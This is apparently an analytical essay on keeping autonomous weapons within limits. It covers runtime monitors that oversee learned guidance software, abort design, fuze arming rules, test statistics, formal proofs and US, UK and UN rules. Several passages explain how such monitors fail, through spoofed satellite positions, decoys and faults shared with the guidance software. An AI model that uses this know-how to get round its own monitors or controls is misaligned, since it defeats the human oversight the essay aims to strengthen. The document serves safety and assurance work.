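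This is a good reason not to allow redirection, but the attacker still loses the strikes. If the enemy can reliably defeat a drone costing thousands of dollars with a pot of paint, commanders will switch the check off or buy drones without it. The objection therefore holds for conditions that are easy to fake. It has much less force against a deadline, since the enemy can't easily change the weapon's clock. Where an easily faked sign could be genuine, the weapon should refer the decision to the operator if it can. For cases where it can't, the commander has to decide before launch whether to accept the lost strikes, though the law still forbids attacking a real ambulance.

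### Where an aborted weapon lands

The missile that hit the *Jagvivek* in 1988 carried no explosive, but it still killed a sailor. Disarming a weapon removes the blast but not its weight, speed or remaining fuel. Self-destruction breaks up the weapon but scatters the pieces.

An abort can also come too late to help. A drone flying at 30 metres a second has 60 metres left if it loses its target two seconds before impact. Over a field it can dive into the ground, but in a street, turning away from an army truck may mean hitting a block of flats. Each attack has a point beyond which stopping is more dangerous than continuing, and the designer and the commander have to decide beforehand what the weapon does past that point.

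If the software chooses where an aborted weapon lands, it also chooses who bears the risk, which goes beyond what the person approved. The commander can avoid this by approving landing places along the route before launch, much as rocket ranges keep people out of areas where debris could fall. But these approvals also go out of date, since a field that was empty in the morning may be full of farm workers by the afternoon.

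This is the most serious of the three objections, because an abort can move the danger from people near a military target to people far from any. An enemy who can trigger aborts could do so while the weapon is over a village. Planners can reduce the risk by routing weapons over empty ground, and a buyer can ask how much of a typical route would let the weapon come down without endangering anyone. In an attack in the middle of a city, there may be nowhere safe for it to come down during the last kilometre.

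## Enforcing the limits outside the guidance software

Guidance software cannot be relied on to enforce the rule that it may call off an attack but never redirect it. Suppose a drone's navigation software has its position wrong by two kilometres, so the drone is over a village but the software places it in the middle of the permitted area. If the same program checks the boundary, it uses the same wrong position and does not call off the attack. A program that has frozen cannot call off the attack either.

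Testing cannot make up for this when the software is learned. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) write in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* that traditional methods might need hundreds of billions of hours of testing to show that an autonomous control system is safe. They were planning a flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another, and they wanted a runtime monitor on board, a separate, simple component that checks behaviour during flight and intervenes when a limit is about to be broken. Engineers then have to show that the monitor works, which is much less work than showing that the neural network does.

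### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime monitors follow a pattern called Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. It originally let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A complex, unverified controller runs the system most of the time, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified one when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

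The hard part is deciding when the monitor should switch control to the backup. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything, but it is already too late to brake. *Certified Control* (2021) therefore distinguishes the safe region, where nothing has gone wrong, from a smaller recovery region, where the backup can still keep the system safe. The monitor has to switch before the system leaves the recovery region.

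*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. On a weapon it only has to abort, so it doesn't need to recognise a tank. A backup that has to fly to one of several approved landing places is more complicated, and engineers may not be able to prove in advance that it always works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. The system keeps a safe plan in reserve and accepts a new command only after checking that a safe plan will still exist afterwards. Groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks stayed apart under this scheme, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

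Most of this research is about keeping vehicles from hitting things, but a weapon is meant to hit its target. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is more relevant to weapons because its framework also checks whether a command would take a car into a restricted region or use up its remaining budget.

### A geofence for drones

NASA's Safeguard is a good example of how a monitor works because NASA published the design and test results. It keeps small civilian drones out of places where they may not fly. Many drones already have a geofence, a boundary on a digital map. But *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, explains that the geofence typically runs on the autopilot's own processor and depends on satellite positioning. Safeguard is a separate unit, so it keeps working if the autopilot fails.

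The unit's inputs are also partly separate. Besides GPS, it can use a second source of position, which in the tests was a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. Before take-off, the operator loads the boundaries and a few figures about how the drone flies.

The drone must stay inside one region and outside any number of others, and the design can also include limits on height and speed. Two geometric methods check whether the drone is about to cross a boundary.

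Safeguard calculates the furthest the drone could travel after the unit ends its flight, a distance called ε, and draws a "terminate" boundary that far inside the real one. Since ε depends on speed, this boundary moves during the flight. Ignoring wind and air resistance, a drone 30 metres up takes about 2.5 seconds to fall, so it lands about 5 metres further on if its motors stop at 2 metres a second, and about 15 metres further on at 6 metres a second. A warning boundary lies further inside, at a distance the operator can adjust.

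Finally, the unit needs the authority to act. NASA normally connects the warning signal to the autopilot, which can turn the drone around. The terminate signal goes to a separate mechanism that the autopilot cannot override and that can, for example, cut the power to the motors or release a parachute.

In one series of flights, the drone repeatedly crossed a boundary while Safeguard only recorded what it would have done, with no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, the drone flew at 8 metres a second towards a road junction that was off limits, and the warning made it bounce back three times. NASA then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning, and the terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the junction.

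Most of these tests ended in a landing because NASA did not want to keep destroying drones. Engineers later brought down two vehicles on purpose to measure how they fell (NASA, 2020). Wind was still a problem in the original work because it can carry a falling drone over the boundary. Later flights kept the monitor independent of the autopilot and added real-time risk assessment (Ancel et al., 2024).

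A weapon could use the same design with few changes to the rules. It would have to stay inside the permitted area and out of other regions, which could include a hospital or a friendly position. The monitor needs only the hospital's outline on a map, so nobody has to train it to recognise hospitals.

### Rockets that end their own flights

Rockets are a closer precedent, because they are fast and can kill people far from where they were supposed to go. Traditionally, an officer on the ground tracks the rocket and sends a command to destroy it if it leaves its corridor. An autonomous flight safety system moves that decision on board. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes NASA's version as an independent, self-contained unit with duplicated processors and navigation sensors. Launch range safety officials determine its rules. According to Tech Briefs, the software can use a fairly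 small set of rule types to reproduce a wide variety of the rules that human officers use.

NASA flew the system on a small rocket at White Sands in April 2006. The system had two GPS sensors and two processors that engineers had programmed independently, each with its own rules. Programming them independently is a sensible precaution because the same mistake is less likely to appear in two programs that different people wrote.

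On the first flight of the Japanese rocket Kairos, in March 2024, the flight termination system detected less speed and thrust than expected and ended the flight after five seconds, according to Space.com's *3rd time’s the charm?*. Gizmodo attributes this to anomalous flight settings. If that is right, the system worked as built but had the wrong limits.

The third Kairos rocket destroyed itself on 5 March 2026, 69 seconds after lift-off and 29 kilometres up, with five satellites on board. That day, Komiya reported for Reuters that the company had found no significant abnormalities. In August the company said the cause was probably static electricity that had built up on the rocket, creating electrical noise that briefly cut communication inside the safety system, according to sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026). TECH+'s *カイロスロケット3号機の失敗原因が判明、静電気対策とリセット機能の不備か* (2026) also points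 to a deficient reset function.

A designer has to decide whether a weapon should abort its flight when a monitor stops sending a signal. Aborting means that a loose connection can destroy a working rocket, but if the weapon flies on, a broken monitor protects nobody, and the failure may go unnoticed until the monitor is needed. A weapon used near civilians should abort. The buyer then has to pay for wiring and sensors reliable enough to make signal loss rare.

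A monitor that checks a weapon's position ten times a second makes 18,000 checks in a half-hour flight. If one reading in 100,000 is badly wrong, and a single bad reading triggers an abort, about 16 percent of flights will be aborted needlessly. Waiting for three bad readings in a row almost eliminates these aborts if the errors are independent, but not if one fault corrupts three or more readings in a row. Waiting also delays a real abort by 0.2 seconds. A weapon flying at 50 metres a second covers ten metres in that time, so the margin inside the boundary must be ten metres wider.

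### Fighters that pull up by themselves

US Air Force F-16 pilots kept flying into the ground, often because they had become disoriented or lost consciousness in a hard turn. Engineers added six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. The systems also tended to go off too early, and these false alarms led pilots to ignore them or switch them off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

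The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls instead. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that it compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

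Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". It makes sense to put preventing collisions last, because pilots will soon switch off a system that interrupts them in low-level flight or combat.

A weapon has no pilot to annoy, and a false abort usually wastes only the weapon, so its buyer can rank preventing a wrong strike above avoiding interference with its flight. Doing no harm should still rank first, because an aborted weapon could cause damage where it comes down. The experience with the F-16 warnings also suggests that units may disable a monitor that keeps wasting their drones. A buyer should therefore ask for the expected rate of false aborts and find out who can turn the monitor off.

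### Monitors for AI pilots

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can switch between its normal controls and experimental software. According to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the Air Force had long kept machine learning out of such work because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A has two forms of independent control. "Safety trips" switch off the experimental software if the aircraft leaves a restricted part of its flight envelope, and a safety pilot on board can switch it off at any time.

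In December 2022, AI flew the aircraft on 12 test flights. An official told AFRL that the safety trips let engineers fly a program, revise it and fly the new version within hours. In 2023, the AI fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

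Putting the limits in a separate monitor helps armies that want to keep changing their software, as Ukraine's and Russia's do. Developers can then revise the guidance software without showing again that the weapon stays inside its permitted area. They still have to repeat the recognition tests, because the monitor does not check what the software recognises.

The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, which reflects well on the AI but provides little evidence about how well the pilots could catch a failure. Flights in September 2024 provide better evidence about limits, because test pilots tried to break them on purpose. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test points over five flights in the X-62A, with a human at the controls and a monitor called Guardrails supervising.

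Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of up to 180 degrees, from the aircraft's current position. If the simulated turn stays inside every limit, the pilot may continue. As the remaining margin *h* shrinks, the monitor mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. The backup's share is e^(−β*h*), where β sets how late and how sharply the backup takes over. The share is close to zero far from the limit and reaches one at the limit.

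The pilots flew at a virtual wall, dived towards a floor of 18,700 feet and pulled hard on the stick. The aircraft stayed inside its area and height limits every time. It briefly exceeded its g-force limits, by fractions of a g, because the monitor used a simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds. The monitor also intervened rather early near the floor. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to address the overshoots and tuning the system to address the early interventions.

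Guardrails should work the same way with an AI pilot, since it checks the aircraft's motion, not the reasons for a command, but these flights tested it only with people. Gradual blending also suits steering better than striking, because a monitor can gently turn a drone away from a boundary but must either allow a strike or prevent it.

### Two conditions before a fuze arms

A weapon's fuze, which sets off the warhead, is already a safety system that doesn't rely on the guidance software. Until the fuze arms, the warhead should not be able to explode. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a briefing from the US Army's fuze division, explains that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to going off by accident. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical conditions before a fuze could arm.

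The American standard, MIL-STD-1316, follows this principle. It requires that no single failure can arm the fuze, and that the chance of the fuze arming before launch is no more than one in a million. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand times can meet that limit if their failures are independent, because both will then fail together once in a million times.

Reviewers can leave complicated software out of this calculation by assuming that it always fails, so the fuze has to meet the limit without it. A similar assumption would be useful for guidance. A developer who wants to show that a weapon cannot strike outside its area should have to assume that the guidance software will steer the weapon out of that area whenever possible.

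The existing standard sets figures for protecting people from accidents until the weapon is a safe distance from the launcher, but they don't cover whether it then hits the right target. In 2016, a Taiwanese petty officer fired a missile in harbour by mistake, but it was still a real launch, and a fuze can't distinguish a mistaken launch from an intended one.

A buyer could also require the runtime monitor's current permission before the weapon can arm. The weapon then could not arm if the monitor had failed, whereas a monitor that can only command an abort has to be working at the moment of danger. An unarmed weapon could still fly into somebody, so the monitor also needs to be able to trigger the abort.

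### Which limits a simple monitor can enforce

Safeguard, the rocket systems and Auto GCAS all compare measurements such as position and speed with stored figures or a map, and none has to recognise anything in a picture. A simple monitor can enforce a weapon's limit if engineers can write it as a comparison of this kind. If they would have to teach the limit with example pictures, the monitor needs perception of its own and is no longer simple.

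| Limit | What the monitor needs | Can a simple monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Area and height | The weapon's position | Yes, if it has a reliable source of position |
| Start and end time | A clock | Yes |
| Number of strikes | A count of releases | Yes on one aircraft; in a group, only if each weapon has its own allowance |
| Valid authorisation | The signature, serial number and expiry time | Yes |
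| Maximum time without a lock | The tracker's report that it has lost the target | Only if the tracker reports the loss |
| Same object as the person selected | Recognition of that object | No |
| Permitted target type | Recognition of the type | No |
| No people nearby | Detection of people, including hidden ones | No |

The limits at the top of the table cover where, when and how often a weapon strikes, while those at the bottom cover what it strikes and who is nearby. A drone with a perfect monitor could therefore still hit the wrong truck, provided it struck inside the permitted area and before the deadline. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, a monitor could have kept it within the grounds of the petrol station but could not have made it pick the right object there.

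A contract should separate the two groups of limits. If it requires a monitor to enforce "all limits in the engagement envelope", the developer will either fail to deliver or supply a second classifier and call it a monitor.

A monitor can catch some changes of target without recognising objects, by checking how far the guidance system's aim point moves. A truck with a top speed of 15 metres a second moves at most 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If the aim point moves 20 metres in that time, the software has probably jumped to another object, and the monitor can end the attack. This check fails if the software switches to another truck right alongside the first. It also fails after a gap in tracking, because the original truck could have moved that far in the meantime.

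Planners can also turn some limits on what a weapon strikes into limits on where it strikes. They can draw a boundary around a hospital building because it stays in one place, but they can't do that for an ambulance, which moves.

The other option is to give the monitor its own perception, for example a second recognition program with an infrared camera. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception in this way. According to the paper, copies of a learned component tend to share the same faults, so the second program should use different algorithms or sensors. If the guidance software picks the wrong object in 5 percent of attacks and the second program catches 90 percent of those mistakes, one attack in 200 still goes wrong. This is a worthwhile improvement, but the remaining error rate is 5,000 times the rate that the fuze standard allows for arming before launch.

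Limits on place and time matter even if they are all a monitor enforces. A working range limit could have saved the airliner Flight 1812. Somebody might still object that such a monitor solves only the easy half of the problem and falsely reassures buyers. That objection is fair if a seller calls the weapon "bounded" without mentioning that the bounds don't cover which truck it hits.

### When guidance and monitor fail together

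A monitor is much less useful if whatever causes the guidance system to fail also causes the monitor to fail. Suppose again that each fails once in a thousand flights. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million flights. If one guidance failure in 20 has a cause that also makes the monitor fail, both fail about once in 20,000 flights, which is 50 times as often. Making the monitor itself ten times more reliable would hardly change that figure, because nearly all the joint failures come from the shared cause.

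Two copies of the same program can fail together because they contain the same faults. *GURU* (2026), which draws on experience with digital controls in nuclear power stations, identifies these shared faults as the main concern and a different design as the established defence. Running the guidance software twice and comparing the results therefore protects against a failing chip, but not against a mistake in the code. A shared battery or circuit board can also disable both copies at once.

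False satellite positions are probably the most important shared cause of failure for weapons. If the guidance system and the monitor both use satellite navigation, an enemy who sends false signals can move the weapon out of its area while both calculate that it is still inside. Rocket ranges have long dealt with the risk of a single wrong position. The American range rules quoted by the National Academies called for "at least two adequate and independent instrumentation data sources" for tracking a launch.

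Deliberate interference also undermines the usual safety calculations. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) argues that existing guarantees assume the monitor's measurements are either correct or wrong at random. Engineers can measure random errors and choose a margin that makes failures as rare as they like, but an enemy can choose the error, and a monitor with a false position may never switch to the backup. A developer who quotes a failure rate for the monitor should therefore have to state whether that rate holds under spoofing.

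NASA's second source of position data, a network of transmitters around the flying area, is not much use over enemy territory. A weapon's monitor can instead check the satellite position against inertial navigation or stored pictures of the ground, and abort if they disagree too much. It shouldn't just trust whichever source puts the weapon inside the permitted area. Aborting when the sources disagree makes it easier for an enemy to cause aborts, but for a strike near a town, a needless abort is better than a hit outside the area.

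A clock can set a cruder limit without any position data. A drone that flies at no more than 50 metres a second and has to stop after 20 minutes cannot get more than 60 kilometres from its launch point in still air. The monitor needs its own clock, started at launch, because a false signal can change the time that a satellite receiver supplies. This limit can protect a town 100 kilometres from the launch point, but it is too coarse to protect a village beside the target.

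A second sensor doesn't help if someone loads the wrong limits, as apparently happened with the first Kairos. The people who set a weapon monitor's limits should also work them out separately from the target coordinates, so that a mistake like the air controller's in Afghanistan doesn't end up in both.

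## Testing and proving that the bounds hold

Developers usually promise that a weapon "stays in its area" and "only hits its target". Nobody can test either promise without a stated failure rate and set of conditions. Warnings can be just as vague. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said during a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. Amodei had a commercial reason to say the opposite, so the warning deserves some weight, but a buyer can't tell from it how often such a system would hit the wrong thing.

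### From a promise to a claim

A testable claim includes a failure that an observer can recognise, a unit for counting, such as flights or attacks, a maximum failure rate, and the conditions under which that rate applies. For example, "stays in its area" might become "in winds of up to 15 metres a second and without spoofing, the weapon leaves the area in fewer than one flight in a million", and "only hits its target" might become "with a similar vehicle within 100 metres, the weapon strikes a lookalike in fewer than one attack in a hundred".

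The error rate depends on which attacks are counted. Suppose one attack in ten has a lookalike near the target, and the weapon hits the lookalike in 9 percent of those. The rate over all attacks is 0.9 percent, so the developer can truthfully claim fewer than one such error in a hundred attacks. But on a street where there is always a van similar to the target, the rate is 9 percent. A buyer should therefore count only attacks in which a lookalike was present.

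The contract also needs a maximum rate of needless aborts.

The claim about the area is 10,000 times as strict as the one about lookalikes, so it needs a mathematical proof as well as tests.

### What a formal proof covers

Tests cover a sample of flights, while a formal proof covers every flight that a mathematical model allows. Engineers model how the weapon and its surroundings can behave, state what must never happen, and prove that it cannot happen in the model. Klein's team produced a proof of this kind for the seL4 kernel.

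In model checking, a program works through every situation that a model of the system can reach. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a study that used this method to check that an autonomous aircraft would always pick the plan that raised the fewest ethical concerns. Nallur objects that the method assumes designers have foreseen the context in which the aircraft operates. Any formal proof has this weakness, because it gives no assurance about situations that its model leaves out.

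A proof published in 2019 deals with the most basic question for a geofence, which is whether a point lies inside a polygon. Mariano Moscato, Laura Titolo, Marco Feliú and César Muñoz, of the National Institute of Aerospace and NASA, started from the winding number method. The method can be pictured as a person standing at the point and watching a friend walk once round the boundary. If the point is inside, the watcher turns through a full circle. If it is outside, the left and right turns cancel out.

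The method is correct with exact numbers, but computers round. A tiny rounding error can put a corner of the polygon on the wrong side of a line, which changes the count. The program can then give the wrong answer even for a point far from any edge. Moscato and colleagues generated a version that issues a warning whenever rounding might have affected the result. They proved that if this version gives an answer instead of a warning, the answer is the same as with exact numbers. A weapon's monitor could treat a warning as "outside".

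That proof covers a single position, so engineers also need a proof about motion to cover a flight. For example, the weapon with a 155-metre margin inside its boundary might have a monitor that checks its position ten times a second. Engineers assume in their model that the measured position is wrong by at most 30 metres, that the weapon flies at no more than 50 metres a second, that the monitor acts within half a second of a measurement, and that stopping takes at most 100 metres.

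1. At the last check that the weapon passed, its measured position was at least 155 metres from the boundary. Its true position was therefore at least 125 metres away.
2. Before the next check, a tenth of a second later, it flew up to 5 metres. That leaves 120.
3. It failed that check, and the monitor acted within half a second. That leaves 95.
4. Stopping took up to 100 metres, so the weapon may end up 5 metres outside.

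The proof fails because the monitor checks the position only at intervals, and a margin of 155 metres is enough only if it measures continuously. With 160 metres, the proof succeeds for every route the weapon could take. Test flights would probably have missed the problem, since the overshoot happens only when the largest position error, full speed and unlucky timing between two checks coincide.

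Each assumption then needs its own evidence. Engineers can collect thousands of position errors on a single flight and measure the stopping distance by deliberately aborting some flights. If the assumed 50 metres a second is the weapon's airspeed, a tailwind of 10 metres a second raises its ground speed to 60, and the proof no longer applies. Like the seL4 proof, this proof also depends on a processor that works correctly, and it offers no protection against spoofing.

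Correct recognition is much harder to prove, because nobody can define mathematically what makes a truck the same truck. Researchers can prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture won't change a network's output, but nearly every pixel changes when a truck turns a corner. Nallur similarly finds it fundamentally difficult to turn the law of war's distinction between military and civilian objects into constraints that software can check.

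### How many tests without a failure

For recognition, testers run attacks and count mistakes. If a weapon strikes a lookalike in a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly choose *n* so that a weapon exactly at the permitted limit would have only a 5 percent chance of passing, which they call 95 percent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

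*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Maximum failure rate | Tests needed, all without failure | Time at ten tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | One month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Ten months |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 820 years |

For small rates, *n* is close to 3/*p*.

A weapon exactly at the limit would pass all 299 tests only one time in 20. This doesn't mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit, as people often assume. If a developer fails, changes nothing important and tries again, a weapon at the limit gets another one-in-20 chance of passing, and after five attempts the chance of at least one pass is 23 percent. A buyer therefore needs the results of every series of tests, including the abandoned ones.

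The test can also reject a good weapon. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 200, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 tests without a mistake. The buyer can allow one mistake, but that takes 473 tests, and the buyer must decide this before testing starts.

Few buyers will fire 299 missiles in tests. Testers can instead mount the seeker on an aircraft, fly it towards the target, record what it locks onto and turn away. This tests target recognition up to the last few seconds before impact, at a fraction of the cost.

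Easily repeated tests raise a different problem, because the formula assumes that tests are independent. Suppose an aircraft makes 30 flights with ten passes on each, or 300 passes in total. The ten passes on one flight share the same light, the same truck and much the same background. If the results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction reduces the 300 passes to about 55 independent tests. Even with no failures, 55 tests only support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 19, well short of one in a hundred.

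### Butler and Finelli's argument

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish that software has a very low failure rate. They were writing about aircraft, whose critical systems were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets this requirement with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand machines running at once.

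Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to avoid this much testing. In the first, developers fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but the last faults appear so rarely that there is hardly any data to extrapolate from. In the second, separate teams write several versions of the program, and developers assume that the versions fail independently and multiply their failure rates. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli added that showing independence at these rates would take as much testing as showing the final rate directly.

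The arithmetic still holds, but researchers have since found ways to use other evidence alongside tests. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed a complicated system backed up by one so simple that it might contain no faults. They showed that the chance of both failing is at most the failure rate of the first multiplied by the probability that the second contains a fault. This avoids the problem with Knight and Leveson's versions, because the hard conditions that can make two faulty programs fail together have no effect on whether a program contains a fault.

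Suppose that 2,995 clean flights of a weapon support the claim that its guidance system leaves the area in fewer than one flight in 1,000. If the monitor's software has at most a one in 1,000 chance of containing a relevant fault, both fail in fewer than one flight in a million. The monitor's figure, however, is a judgment about how good the proof is, and nobody can measure it by counting. The calculation also leaves out shared causes of failure outside the software, such as a common battery.

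Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in Nature in 2023 that they could evaluate self-driving cars between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster by concentrating a simulation on dangerous moments. This makes it practical to test a claimed failure rate of one in a million, but only for dangers that the simulation includes.

A reviewer should reject a claimed failure rate of "one in a million" if the developer's only evidence is test flights. The claim can be reasonable if the developer provides a proof, measures everything the proof assumes, and explicitly excludes spoofing from the claim.

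### New terrain, weather, decoys and software

An average over all tests can hide a bad result in one condition. If only 30 of the 299 tests took place in snow, then at the same confidence, the weapon could still hit the wrong object in up to 9.5 percent of attacks in snow. To support an error rate of at most one in a hundred in snow, the buyer needs 299 tests in snow. Doing the same for twelve combinations of terrain and weather would take 3,588 tests.

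Civilian engineers handle the problem by testing vehicles where they will operate. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering firm, points out that parts of the safety case for a self-driving vehicle apply only to one location, and argues that much of the full-system testing should happen on the route the vehicle will use. An army can't test on the enemy's roads, but it can test on similar ones and list the conditions it has covered. A commander who sends the weapon into other conditions should know that the test results no longer apply.

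Decoys are harder to test for than snow because an enemy will look for whatever fools the weapon. Suppose a weapon's only weakness is that a particular pattern of netting makes it mistake a bus for a missile launcher. The weapon can pass every test if that pattern never appears on the test range, but may encounter it in every attack once the enemy discovers it.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses a case from philosophy to explain why a good record is not enough. A tank crew's data feed, which has always been reliable, shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the feed, but by chance there really are civilians there. The crew's belief is true, and the feed's record justifies it, yet the crew doesn't know that civilians are present, because the screen would have shown the same thing if no civilians had been there.

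Testers can turn this into a procedure by repeating a run in which the weapon found the selected truck, this time with a lookalike in the truck's place. If the weapon strikes again, it wasn't distinguishing the truck from the lookalike in the first run, even though that run counted as a success. For deliberate deception, how long a skilled team took to fool the weapon and how much they spent are more informative than a failure rate.

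Software updates also put the results out of date. *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs of the British defence company QinetiQ, warns that one version may still be in acceptance testing while ideas about how to use the system keep changing, so there may be "no stable baseline". A developer who changes the recognition software every two weeks and repeats 299 tests each time must run 7,774 tests a year.

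Replaying old recordings through the new version reduces the work of testing and is a good way to check whether the software still recognises what it recognised before. But a recording can't show what the camera would have seen if the new version had steered differently. Developers who tune their software on the same recordings will also eventually pass the test without having improved anything, so the buyer should keep some recordings secret.

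### What simulation adds

Zenzic (2022), a British organisation for self-driving transport, describes testing vehicles in both virtual and real environments, using purpose-designed scenarios instead of enormous distances on the road. This method depends on the simulation being reliable and comparable to the place where the vehicle will drive. Simulation is even more attractive for weapons, because testers can simulate events that no range could safely stage with a live weapon, such as a crew surrendering as the drone arrives or an ambulance overtaking a tank in fog.

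A simulation can also mislead, and running it more often doesn't help. Suppose that reflections on a wet road affect 2 percent of real attacks and make the weapon fail in half of them. If the programmers left reflections out, the weapon could complete a million simulated attacks without failing and still fail in 1 percent of real attacks.

Stop Killer Robots objected to the UN draft's reference to testing with "realistic simulations" in *Box IV* (2026), its March statement to the Geneva talks. It cautioned that such tests can give only indications of how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and could not reliably test more complex ones.

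A deterministic system can still be hard to test. A neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same output every time it receives the same picture, but there are too many possible pictures to test them all, and field trials cover far fewer of them than simulation does. The best reply to the campaigners is that developers should use simulation to look for failures. Any failure they find is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that the bounds hold until real flights show the same result.

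Testers can check how well the simulation matches reality by flying 50 real attacks, recreating each one in the simulation and comparing the results. If the weapon failed in five real attacks and the simulation reproduces only two of those failures, the simulation is missing too much to support a claim about failure rates. This check works for a single drone heading for a truck. The campaigners' objection remains strong for a group of 20 drones that react to each other and to the enemy, because nobody can fly enough real attacks to make the comparison.

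### American and British test rules

The American test rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which is still current, expressly includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection".

The directive requires a weapon to have demonstrated its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. These conditions include enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. If the way the weapon operates changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again to show that its safety features still work.

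According to *Realistic Operational Conditions*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), a realistic test uses typical operators and maintainers, weapons representative of production models, an adequate imitation of the enemy and the expected pace of wartime operations. Testers should also cover the whole attack and include cyber security. These demands are sensible for a target lock, because a prototype with a hand-picked camera, flown by the company's best pilot, may perform much better than a mass-produced drone flown by a tired conscript.

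The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests, done during development. It recommends evaluating a system repeatedly as its capabilities grow, which suits software better than one large trial at the end. But in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half the staff of the office that would check the final result.

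JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, contains the British Ministry of Defence's main rules on military AI and requires testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Contractors also work under Defence Standard 00-056, which requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety cases suit bounded weapons well because a case for flying a drone over open farmland doesn't cover flying it over a city, which needs a new argument.

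None of these documents sets a general maximum rate for hitting the wrong object. The buyer has to put the number in the contract.

### Testing and predictability in the UN text

Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should use testing, among other measures, to ensure that the people concerned understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. The July 2026 draft called for tests in realistic and variable operational environments. It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC considered these paragraphs essential to meaningful human control, since a commander can't control a weapon whose behaviour nobody can anticipate.

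On 3 September the chair softened the requirement about understanding. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair reasoned that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". A manufacturer could satisfy the new wording by supplying a good manual, even if no operator reads it. A buyer can restore the stronger requirement by having operators predict what the weapon will do in a set of recorded situations and then showing them what it did.

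Some delegations also objected that terms in the same paragraph had no agreed meaning in the law of war. The chair tried to keep the terms by explaining them, but the adopted text dropped predictability and reliability. States could bring them back. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the review conference in November agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its content or legal status.

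Losing the words "adequately reliable" matters less to a buyer than to a diplomat. The phrase would have left open whether one wrong strike in a hundred was adequate, and a buyer can set a stricter standard than either version by putting a figure in the contract.

### Legal review and what reopens it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds the United Kingdom but not the United States, though the Pentagon's own rules also require legal reviews.

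The lawyer reviewing a guided weapon mainly has to decide whether soldiers can direct it at a particular military target in the circumstances they expect. That depends on test results. If the weapon confuses lorries with ambulances only from directly above, the lawyer can approve it on condition that it attacks from the side. A review that states such conditions helps a commander much more than one that only records the word "lawful".

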